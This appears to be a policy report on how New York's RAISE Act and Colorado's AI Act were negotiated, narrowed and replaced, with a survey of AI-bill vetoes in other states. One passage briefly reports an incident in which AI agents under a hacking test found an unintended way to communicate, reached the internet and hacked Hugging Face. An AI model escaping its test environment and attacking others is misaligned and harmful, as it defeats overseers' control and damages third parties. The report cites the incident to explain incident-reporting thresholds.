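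State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. On June 12, 2025, the Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. These margins were large enough to override a veto, but as in California, party loyalty and the calendar made an override unlikely. The bill did not reach Hochul until December, months after the regular session, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025).

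Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, but legislators could not accept it, and the talks stalled. MultiState wrote that her alternative was reportedly a veto. The two sides eventually agreed to use California's wording as the base and add some stronger provisions.

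Hochul signed the act on December 19, a week after President Trump signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In her approval message, she called the coming changes "certain clarifications". The second bill, S8828, which the New York State Senate passed in January 2026, went much further. It repeals and replaces the whole article of law that the RAISE Act had created.

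The Assembly's version of the second bill, A9449, appeared the day before the 2026 session opened, and the Senate's, S8828, followed two days later. PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* records a vote of 19 to 0 in the Senate Rules Committee and 58 to 1 in the full Senate on January 28, the same margin as for the stricter text the previous June. The Assembly substituted the Senate bill for its own and passed it on March 11. Hochul signed the bill on March 27. It moved the start of the developers' duties to January 1, 2027.

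The text that Hochul signed in December was due to take effect on March 19, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, but the second bill did not reach her until March 20. For eight days, New York therefore technically had a ban on releasing unreasonably risky AI models. The attorney general had little reason to enforce it, since both chambers had already voted to replace it.

### Four versions of the act

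Press reports and the text of SB 53 are the main evidence for what Hochul first proposed, so parts of that column are uncertain.

| Provision | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, as reported | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same | Main duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue, as in SB 53 | Main duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue; a few duties for smaller developers |
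| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing; smaller models trained to imitate them | Same, but imitations only if their computing cost over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, as in SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None, as in SB 53 | None; large developers describe their use of outside evaluators |
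| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, officers and advisers | No section | Unclear | No section |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, once an incident has definitely happened | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 5 percent of total training costs, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | Reportedly a flat $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
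| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Unclear | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

### What legislators removed before the vote

The bill Gounardes introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would also have protected people who warned the company or the attorney general about serious risks. The text the Senate passed in June contains neither provision.

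Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) nevertheless lists both among the provisions that the 2026 amendment removed. This mistake attributes to Hochul concessions that the sponsors had already made. According to MultiState, Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because his office believed New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in it.

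Legislators made other concessions that drew less attention. Under the first text, a developer could share responsibility for harm that someone else caused if its activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Under the June text, the developer could share responsibility only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and better safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. Legislators also dropped a rule against contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

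They also changed the fines before the bill reached Hochul, in a way that favored the largest companies. Fines of 5 percent and 15 percent of a developer's training spending became $10 million and $30 million in the June text. For a developer that had spent $200 million on training, the amounts were the same under both texts. A developer that had spent $2 billion could have been fined $100 million for a first violation under the first text, but only $10 million under the June text.

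### What the governor's changes removed

The most important loss was the ban on risky releases. If a developer's tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the June text would have required the developer to hold the model back until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The final law, like SB 53, allows a large developer to release the model if its own safety framework permits it and it publishes a summary of its assessment.

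The state also lost ways to check on developers. The June text would have let the attorney general and the homeland security division demand a developer's safety plan with almost no redactions. It would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a company to stop breaking the law. The final text includes none of these provisions. Its section on violations provides only for fines, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, but that section sets no fine for failing to do so.

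The revenue test decides which companies count as large. City & State noted that many AI developers have raised millions or billions of dollars from investors but earn little, and that Chinese companies also generally have lower revenue. A start-up that had spent $300 million training a frontier model but had nothing to sell would have needed a full safety plan under the June text, while the final law would require only a basic report on each new model and reports of serious incidents. A new competitor could therefore build a dangerous model before it earned much money, although MultiState's conclusion that both versions cover the most advanced developers is true of established companies.

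Hochul's proposal would have given companies 15 days to report an incident, so the sponsors considered the return of the 72-hour deadline a significant win. But the final deadline applies to far fewer events. The June text required developers to report the theft of a model, a critical failure of its controls or a model acting without a user's request, whenever the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law follows SB 53's narrower definition, under which theft and loss of control usually count only if they cause death or injury, so a developer might not have to report the theft of even the world's most capable model.

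*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a test of their hacking skills, found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The June text would probably have required a report within 72 hours, but under the final text, a hack that injured nobody might not count as a reportable incident.

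The final law is stricter than the June bill in a few respects. It covers risks to more than 50 people, while the June bill's threshold was 100. Large developers must register with the state, name their main owners and pay a share of the new office's costs. Every three months, they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last requirement adds less than it seems to, because the June bill's ban would have covered some internal use, for which the final law requires only reports. The bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

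### Whether lobbying gutted the act

Technology companies lobbied against the June text, and Hochul then proposed scaling the bill back, as Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's announcement of the signing, mentioned "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", a rough figure from an opponent of that lobbying. A super PAC with money from technology investors was also campaigning against Bores, who was running for Congress. None of this shows which company asked for which change, or what Hochul would have done without the lobbying.

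The outcome suited the industry. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce "patchwork policy". California's SB 53 had itself changed significantly at the request of AI developers, according to City & State. Because Hochul started from its text, she carried concessions that companies had won in California into New York's law.

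Her changes were also defensible on the merits. The June bill told developers to adopt "appropriate" safeguards and avoid "unreasonable" risk, but gave little guidance on what those words required. The final law lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, from cybersecurity to the internal use of models. A company can use largely the same framework in New York and California, and by January 2027 it will have had a year's practice under California's law.

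Vagueness does not explain all the changes. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million fine to a $10 million one, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, though both amounts are equally clear. She could also have resolved her objection to the ban by asking legislators to define unreasonable risk or let an agency define it, but the ban was removed instead. The charge that she gutted the act is therefore fair when applied to the duty not to release dangerous models, which had been the bill's strongest protection.

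It is less fair to the act's disclosure rules. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Compared with SB 53, the final act has a faster reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a regulator with more power. But unlike New York's act, California's law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies, and Illinois went further than both states in July 2026 by requiring audits. New York's act also added less than its list of requirements suggests, because California already required the same companies to publish safety frameworks.

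### What the Department of Financial Services can still change

The sponsors' most valuable gain may be the new office, because it can add to the law without new legislation. SB 53 gives no similar power to the California agency that receives its reports. New York's office may adopt rules to carry out the act "as needed" and may consider requiring more reports, such as follow-up information after an incident and copies of companies' safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the department, a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade, may seek a similar role in AI.

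Rules could restore some of what was in the June text. For example, the office could ask for details of a company's tests or define loss of control broadly. It probably could not bring back the ban on risky releases or require yearly audits, because a court would likely see either as a new duty that only the legislature could create.

The office could also make the law easier on companies. It may let a large developer send its summaries of internal risks less often than every three months if the developer asks, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking. The office can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if it finds the federal one substantially equivalent or stricter. If the office interprets "substantially equivalent" loosely, it could weaken the 72-hour deadline that the sponsors fought to keep.

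The governor nominates the head of the department and so has much influence over the new office. Under the June text, developers would have sent incident reports to the attorney general. They will now send them to the office, which must consider forwarding them to the attorney general but is not required to do so. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and legislative leaders will receive only anonymized totals, starting in 2028. But the office may share reports with other government bodies, and Narayan argues that it could send them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

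The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), was still small in the autumn of 2026. On September 21 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. Registration opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. After that, the office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

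Progress on the rules is harder to judge. Spangler's September report on the office covered its plans for registration, enforcement and annual reports but mentioned no draft rules. The act, unlike Colorado's, sets no deadline for issuing rules. Its reporting duties begin on January 1 even if DIGIT has issued none. In that case, developers would have to decide for themselves what counts as a reportable loss of control.

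## Why did Colorado postpone its AI Act and then replace it before it took effect?

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act because the governor who signed it, many of the businesses it covered and eventually its own sponsor wanted a lighter law, though they took two years to agree on one. Legislators postponed the act in August 2025 after failing to settle who should pay when an AI system discriminates. The governor's working group had published an outline of the replacement before xAI sued in April 2026. The lawsuit may matter more to the new act, because the court's April order also stops the state from enforcing any replacement.

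### What the 2024 act required

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about a person or were a substantial factor in one. If an employer used software to score job applicants and interviewed only the highest scorers, the software counted as high-risk. The company that built the software was a developer under the act, the employer was a deployer, and each had its own duties.

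Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. A company could therefore discriminate without meaning to, for example if its software learned to mark down applicants with career gaps and so rejected more women than men.

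The act also required companies to take precautions. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company that took them would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A deployer had to run a risk-management program, review each system every year and complete impact assessments, which were written analyses of a system's purpose, data and risk of discrimination. If it found that a system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A developer had to give deployers the information they needed for their assessments, publish a summary of its high-risk systems and report risks of discrimination within 90 days of learning about them.

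A deployer also had to tell people affected by these decisions that it was using a high-risk system, let them correct wrong personal data and let them appeal an unfavorable decision, to a human reviewer if technically feasible. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could avoid some duties, including the impact assessments, if they did not train the system on their own data. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

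The act never took effect in the ordinary sense, even though the legislature's record lists it as effective on May 17, 2024, the day Governor Polis signed it. Companies' duties under the act were originally due to begin on February 1, 2026, but they never did.

### A signature with reservations

State Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. The Senate passed it 23 to 11 on May 3. On May 8, the last day, the House passed an amended version 41 to 22, and the Senate then passed that version 28 to 7.

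Rodriguez had planned for Colorado to act alongside Connecticut. He had drafted the bill with a Connecticut senator who was sponsoring an identical one, but Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto the Connecticut version, according to *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, an article in The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site. Polis's administration urged Rodriguez to turn his bill into a task force, but the attorney general's office testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

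Polis signed the act anyway, with a letter explaining his reservations. He objected that discrimination laws usually prohibit discriminatory conduct, while the act regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" (DLA Piper, 2024). He also complained of a "complex compliance regime" and worried that differing state rules would hold back innovation. He asked legislators to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, thought the statement "sounded more like a veto".

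His point about intent was overstated. Since 1971, American employment law has allowed claims over hiring practices that exclude a protected group without good business reason, whatever the employer intended. Colorado's act covered only "unlawful" effects, so it built on such laws. The complaint about complexity was stronger. A firm with 60 employees that bought an off-the-shelf hiring tool would have needed a risk program and an impact assessment for software it could not inspect.

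Governor Polis could have vetoed the act without risk of an override, because the legislature had adjourned. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that the Consumer Technology Association and some technology companies had asked for a veto. Polis instead signed the act and relied on the 21 months before its duties began, which he told The Colorado Sun (2024) and other reporters would leave "ample time for any improvements".

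Polis started on those improvements less than a month after signing the act. On June 13, 2024, he, Rodriguez (the act's author) and Attorney General Phil Weiser (its enforcer) jointly promised to revise it. They wanted to narrow its definition of AI, shift duties from small deployers to developers, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. They were also open to a delay. Because all three had told companies to expect a different law, a company could reasonably put off preparing for the original one.

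### Two failed rewrites and a new date

Agreeing on a different law was much harder. A task force set up by the legislature reported in February 2025 that its members firmly disagreed about several central provisions, including the duty of reasonable care. On April 28, nine days before the regular session ended, Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, which would have dropped that duty and exempted more small companies. He could not get both businesses and consumer groups to support it, and a week later he asked a Senate committee to kill it.

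The same day, Polis, Weiser and other leading Democrats asked legislators to postpone the act until January 2027. A late attempt in the House to attach a delay to another bill failed. The act would therefore take effect as written in February 2026 unless legislators met again before then or moved very quickly in January.

Polis called legislators back in August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap that followed federal tax cuts, and put the AI act on the agenda. Rodriguez's new bill, SB25B-004, would originally have replaced the act with a shorter one about disclosure and made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination, so that a rejected job applicant could recover the full damages from either company. Developers objected that they could not control how customers used their products. After a tentative compromise collapsed, Rodriguez cut the bill so that it only changed the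 date the act would take effect.

The final version moved the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and left the rest largely intact, according to a later update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. The new date fell several weeks after the 2026 regular session ended, so legislators had one more full session to find a replacement.

### The working group and the lawsuit

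Polis handed the negotiations to a working group that included industry and consumer representatives. In March 2026 he released its framework, which removed the bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk and relied mainly on notices to consumers. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* shows that the framework kept the three-year record-keeping requirement and again left details to the attorney general.

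The framework also proposed a way to settle the liability dispute. A developer would be liable for discrimination if a deployer used its system as designed, and the deployer would be liable if it altered the system or used it in a way the developer had not intended. Bloomberg Government reported that the governor's office claimed broad support for the framework from industry and consumer advocates.

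xAI sued on April 9. Its complaint made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI (2026) argued that the act would force developers to conform their speech to a "State-enforced orthodoxy". It also attacked an exception in the definition of discrimination for the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

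The Justice Department joined the lawsuit on April 24. It had a right to intervene because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join equal protection cases of general public importance. In its own complaint, the department argued that deployers who feared liability for unequal results would adjust their systems by race or sex to equalize those results, which would itself be discrimination. Some companies might well have done that, but a company could also have dropped a criterion that screened people out for no good reason, and Colorado's act did not treat every disparity as unlawful. No court has ruled on the argument.

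The intervention was the first time the Trump administration had gone to court against a state AI law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* linked it to the president's December 2025 executive order, which had created a task force to challenge such laws in court.

On the day the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, Weiser and both opponents agreed to ask for a pause, and Weiser said he would not enforce the act until he had finished writing rules. Magistrate Judge Chung granted the request on April 27. The order prohibits investigations as well as penalties, and it applies to any law that replaced SB 24-205 in that session.

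Rodriguez introduced that law, SB 26-189, four days later. The Senate passed it on May 7 by 34 votes to 1, and the House on May 9 by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on May 14, three days short of two years after he signed the original. He had 30 days to act on the session's remaining bills, but CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that this was the first he signed after the session.

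Most Republicans had opposed the 2024 bill, but several Republican senators signed on as sponsors of its replacement.

### What the new act kept

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Technology that uses personal data and materially influences such a decision | Redefined |
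| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | No such duty | Removed |
| Risk-management program | Deployers | No such duty | Removed |
| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Deployers | No such duty | Removed |
| Public summary of systems and risks | Developers and deployers | No such duty | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No such duty | Removed |
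| Information from developers to deployers | Enough to complete an impact assessment | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions | Kept in lighter form |
| Notice that a system is in use | To each consumer | A prominent public notice is enough | Kept in lighter form |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Principal reasons and the system's role | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days | Kept in lighter form |
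| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person with power to change the decision | Kept on different terms |
| Records | At least three years | At least three years | Kept |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any system meant to interact with consumers | Not in this act; a separate 2026 act covers chatbots | Moved |
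| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | No exemption based on size | Widened |
| Discrimination lawsuits under older laws | No rule for dividing fault | Developers and deployers share liability according to fault | Added |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually with 60 days to fix violations until 2030 | Softened |

The new act removed nearly all the requirements that would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. If a hiring tool scores a woman's application too low for an interview, SB 26-189 lets her learn that the tool played a part, correct a wrong employment date and ask for a person to review the application, but she cannot learn whether the tool rejects women more often than men. The employer may not know either, since the act does not require it to check. The 2024 act required an impact assessment and an annual review,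 which should have addressed that question.

Colorado's new act may require human review less often than the old one, but it describes in much more detail what a review involves. The old act let people appeal to a human "if technically feasible", which it nearly always is. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 50,000 applicants may argue that reviewing thousands of rejections does not meet that standard. Under the new act, the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output and not simply default to it.

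The act covers fewer health decisions than its definition suggests. Hospitals, health insurers and others subject to the federal medical privacy law are exempt from most of it, except when they make employment decisions. They only have to give patients a general notice, with fuller disclosures when they use a system to decide who qualifies for financial help. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms are also treated as complying with the act in their insurance business.

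The new act is firmer on liability than its predecessor. A developer can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws when a customer uses its product as intended, and the two companies share fault according to what each did. A contract cannot make one company cover the cost of the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large software vendor could use its standard terms to shift all the risk to an employer or landlord.

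The attorney general remains the only enforcer of the notice and review duties. The 60-day chance to fix a violation does not protect a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. But the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would need two fifths of one additional employee. The department will also have less information, because companies no longer have to report discrimination when they find it.

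### Which pressures came before the suit

The lawsuit cannot explain why Colorado gave up the duty of reasonable care. Rodriguez had proposed dropping it a year earlier, and the final act closely follows a framework that the working group published the month before xAI sued. Legislators also had reason to hurry without the suit, because the session ended in mid-May and the old act was due to take effect on June 30. If anything, the April order eased some of the pressure, because it meant the state could not enforce the old act on that date.

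The president's executive order also came late, about three and a half months after the postponement. It may have made the old act look harder to defend, but replacing the act did not end federal objections. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

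Businesses had pressed for changes from the start. In a letter published by AFSA (2024), which represents consumer lenders, a group of trade associations told Polis a week after the signing that most of their concerns "remain unaddressed" and that the act would harm companies large and small. Ruthie Barko of the industry group TechNet warned that the state could become an island of regulation. Companies and their lobbyists said that entrepreneurs might avoid or leave Colorado. The act never took effect, so nobody could check these predictions against how businesses behaved under it.

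Polis had doubts even earlier, in the weeks before the bill passed, and he did more than anyone else to keep the act open to revision. He negotiated the June 2024 promise, put the act on the special session's agenda and set up the working group. But when he asked for a delay in May 2025, he did not get one. His doubts and industry's objections were enough to put the act's future in doubt, but legislators still needed a replacement that could pass.

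The dispute over liability explains much of the two-year wait. Once legislators were ready to drop the preventive duties, lawsuits under older discrimination laws became the main remedy for people whom an AI system had treated unfairly, so developers and deployers had strong reasons to fight over who would be liable. They disagreed over the joint liability in Rodriguez's August 2025 bill, but both could accept the 2026 framework, which divided liability by fault.

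Bad drafting is at best a partial explanation. The act imposed heavy requirements on small deployers, and Rodriguez accepted early on that it needed work. But legislators could have fixed that problem by exempting more small firms. Instead, they removed the duty of care for the largest companies too, and the new act has no exemption for small ones.

### How the delay helped to end the act

While the February 2026 start date stood, failed negotiations helped the act's defenders, because the 2024 text would take effect if there was no agreement. The August postponement removed that advantage for the entire next session. Without the postponement, legislators would have returned in January 2026 less than three weeks before the start date, and would probably have negotiated a replacement with the old act already in force. By then, some companies would have finished their first impact assessments,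 and some consumers would have used their right to appeal.

Legislators might still have repealed the act if it had taken effect. A law can also gain opponents once it is in force, and poor implementation in the first few months could have strengthened the case against it.

The delay gave opponents only part of what they wanted, because it set a new deadline. Businesses that refused to compromise in spring 2026 faced the full 2024 act on June 30, at least until the court intervened. Consumer groups would have had much less to bargain with if legislators had postponed the act indefinitely. The deadline probably helps explain why the new act, SB 26-189, kept some duties that Polis had wanted to drop. His June 2024 plan would have ended advance disclosure and sent consumers' appeals to the attorney general instead of the company. SB 26-189 still requires notice before a decision and human review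 by the company afterward.

### How each side judged the replacement

Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quoted the sponsors as saying that the new act protected consumers while "not being onerous" for developers and businesses. The consumer advocates who backed the March framework gave up preventive duties that had never applied to anyone. In return, they got a substantive right to human review and a clearer path to suing developers under existing law. The trade was defensible, but it relies on individuals to discover discrimination that they will seldom be able to see.

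Businesses liked the new act better than the old one but objected to the proposed rules under it. At the attorney general's hearing on October 26, 2026, technology companies, banks and others complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In written comments for the same hearing, Crenshaw acknowledged that the October 6 revision improved on the first draft but said that parts of it still went beyond the statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce particularly wanted a narrower rule on when to presume that a system has materially influenced a decision. A company owes consumers notice and review only if its system materially influences a decision, so a narrower presumption would make it easier to argue that the act does not apply. Crenshaw also objected that the state had not estimated what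 compliance would cost.

### The new act and the court order

SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, even if the attorney general has not finished the rules by then. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* says the date depends on whether the rules are finished in time, but the signed text contains no such condition.

The April pause on enforcement lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI has not yet had to make. Bloomberg Government reported that the passage of a replacement law could also trigger the deadline for that request, but the order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules. If the attorney general adopts the rules in late December, the request will be due in late January, and the court will then need time to decide. As of November 16, the only activity in the case since April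 was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

Companies may therefore owe consumers notices and human review from January 1 while the state cannot act against companies that fail to provide them. As worded, the order protects every company, not only xAI, and permanently bars the state from acting on violations that occur during the pause. It may in effect give businesses the grace period that the attorney general has so far declined to write into the rules. Businesses cannot tell how long that period will last, and the order does not specify what happens if xAI never files. Individuals can still sue over discrimination under older laws.

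xAI will have a harder case against the new act. The duty of reasonable care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity are all gone. What remains for a free speech claim is mostly the requirement that companies disclose facts about their systems, and courts have often upheld rules of that kind.

Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office wrote the act's rules, won the November election for governor and will succeed Polis, who could not run again (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx to become Colorado’s next governor*). Secretary of State Jena Griswold is projected to succeed Weiser as attorney general (KOAA, 2026, *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General*). Both will start in January, days after the act takes effect. Griswold will replace Weiser as the defendant in the lawsuit, and his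 promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional" violations will not bind her. As governor, Weiser will be able to sign or veto any further changes to the law.

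## How often have other states vetoed, narrowed or dropped AI rules?

As in California, New York and Colorado, ambitious AI bills in other states seldom become law as first written. Of 23 prominent state measures from 2024 to 2026, governors or legislatures blocked or weakened eight after passage. Another eight stalled or were narrowed before passage, and seven became law and have kept their terms so far. Newsom issued most of the outright vetoes. In other states, bills usually failed earlier because a governor threatened a veto or a legislative leader refused to hold a vote. In 2026, pressure from the White House also became a common reason. Illinois resisted that pressure and passed the country's strictest audit rule almost unanimously.

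### How often governors veto any bill

Governors routinely veto bills. Newsom vetoed about 16 percent of the bills that reached him in 2024 and about 13 percent in 2025. Hochul has vetoed roughly one bill in six or seven, not counting those she signed only after winning a chapter amendment. In Virginia, Youngkin vetoed 157 of 916 bills in 2025, or 17 percent, and amended another 159, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Completes Action on Legislation* (2025).

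By that standard, Newsom was not especially hostile to AI bills in 2024. He signed 17 bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. At his usual rate, he would have vetoed about three bills while signing that many.

Legislatures almost never override vetoes, and none has overridden any of the five AI vetoes counted here. Virginia's House Democrats tried to overturn 13 of Youngkin's vetoes in April 2025 and failed every time (Schmidt, 2025, *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown*). They held 51 of 100 House seats, far short of the two thirds needed.

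Most AI bills never reach a governor. In December 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that state legislatures had over a thousand AI bills before them and had already passed over a hundred, a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois (Beecher Local's *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker ‘totally unreasonable’* (2025)). Sacks wanted fewer state laws and so had a reason to make the numbers look large, but trackers of state legislation describe a similar picture. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported thousands of bills debated and hundreds enacted so far. Most of the enacted laws, such as those setting up study committees or school guidelines, placed no duty on AI companies.

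If about one AI bill in ten passes, a single bill's failure is weak evidence of a campaign against it. Better evidence comes from bills that won a vote or a committee's approval and then faced opposition from someone who could stop them.

### Newsom's other vetoes

Newsom vetoed at least three more AI bills in 2024 and 2025. In September 2024, he vetoed AB 2286, which would have required a trained human on board heavy driverless vehicles. He thought state regulators were already dealing with the subject.

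In October 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have made employers tell workers about automated decision systems and have a person review certain decisions to discipline or fire them. He objected that the notice rules would cover even harmless tools, much as he had objected that SB 1047 would cover even basic functions. The same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, for example by encouraging self-harm. He feared that companies would respond by blocking minors altogether.

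Both subjects came back in new laws within a year. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 947, a new No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Chamber of Commerce had led the opposition to the new version, complaining of "overly broad definitions". Three weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and allows children who suffer actual harm to sue.

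Counting SB 53, the subjects of three vetoed California bills have returned in signed laws within a year. California legislators have often responded to a veto by writing another draft. This is easier because the Legislature meets every year, the same party controls it and the governor's office, and most of the sponsors have kept their seats.

### Colorado's approach in Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

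Virginia came closest to joining Colorado when its legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025. *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025) describes duties much like Colorado's. Companies that built or used high-risk AI would have had to adopt safeguards against algorithmic discrimination. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto on February 19, arguing that nobody had properly analyzed how the liability rules and impact assessments would affect smaller businesses.

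Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican facing a Democratic legislature, vetoed the bill on March 24. In his message (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he called the framework rigid and warned of an "especially onerous burden" on small firms without large legal departments. He also argued that existing laws dealt with discrimination and privacy. Those laws do address both, but, as in Colorado, they mostly help people who already suspect unfair treatment.

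In Connecticut, the governor stopped a similar bill twice without a veto. State Senator James Maroney, who had worked with Rodriguez on the Colorado act, sponsored the bill, SB 2. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 on April 24, 2024, after a compromise offer failed to satisfy Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat. Lamont thought the bill was premature and risky for the state's economy, and that AI regulation was better left to Congress or a group of states. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) reported that Microsoft and IBM favored the bill and that Google had moved from opposed to neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members are mostly small or mid-sized companies, opposed it.

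House Speaker Matt Ritter had suggested he might allow a vote unless the administration openly threatened a veto. Lamont then told reporters he would veto the bill, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) from CBIA, the state's main business association. Ritter never called the bill for a vote, and it died on May 8.

Maroney tried again in 2025 with a much weaker bill. Late amendments cut the annual impact assessments and the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination, leaving mostly disclosure requirements, and the Senate passed it. Lamont threatened another veto, and Ritter again declined to hold a vote. Lamont's chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, argued that a state with 1 percent of the country's population should not be among the first to regulate AI, CT Mirror (2025) reported. That objection applied however the bill was worded, which may be why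 two rounds of concessions did not resolve it.

On May 29, 2026, Governor Ned Lamont signed a different bill, SB 5, which his office had helped write. His office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we can no longer wait for Washington", nearly the opposite of his position two years earlier. Colorado had also retreated by then, and several states had acted on chatbots, so Connecticut no longer had to go first.

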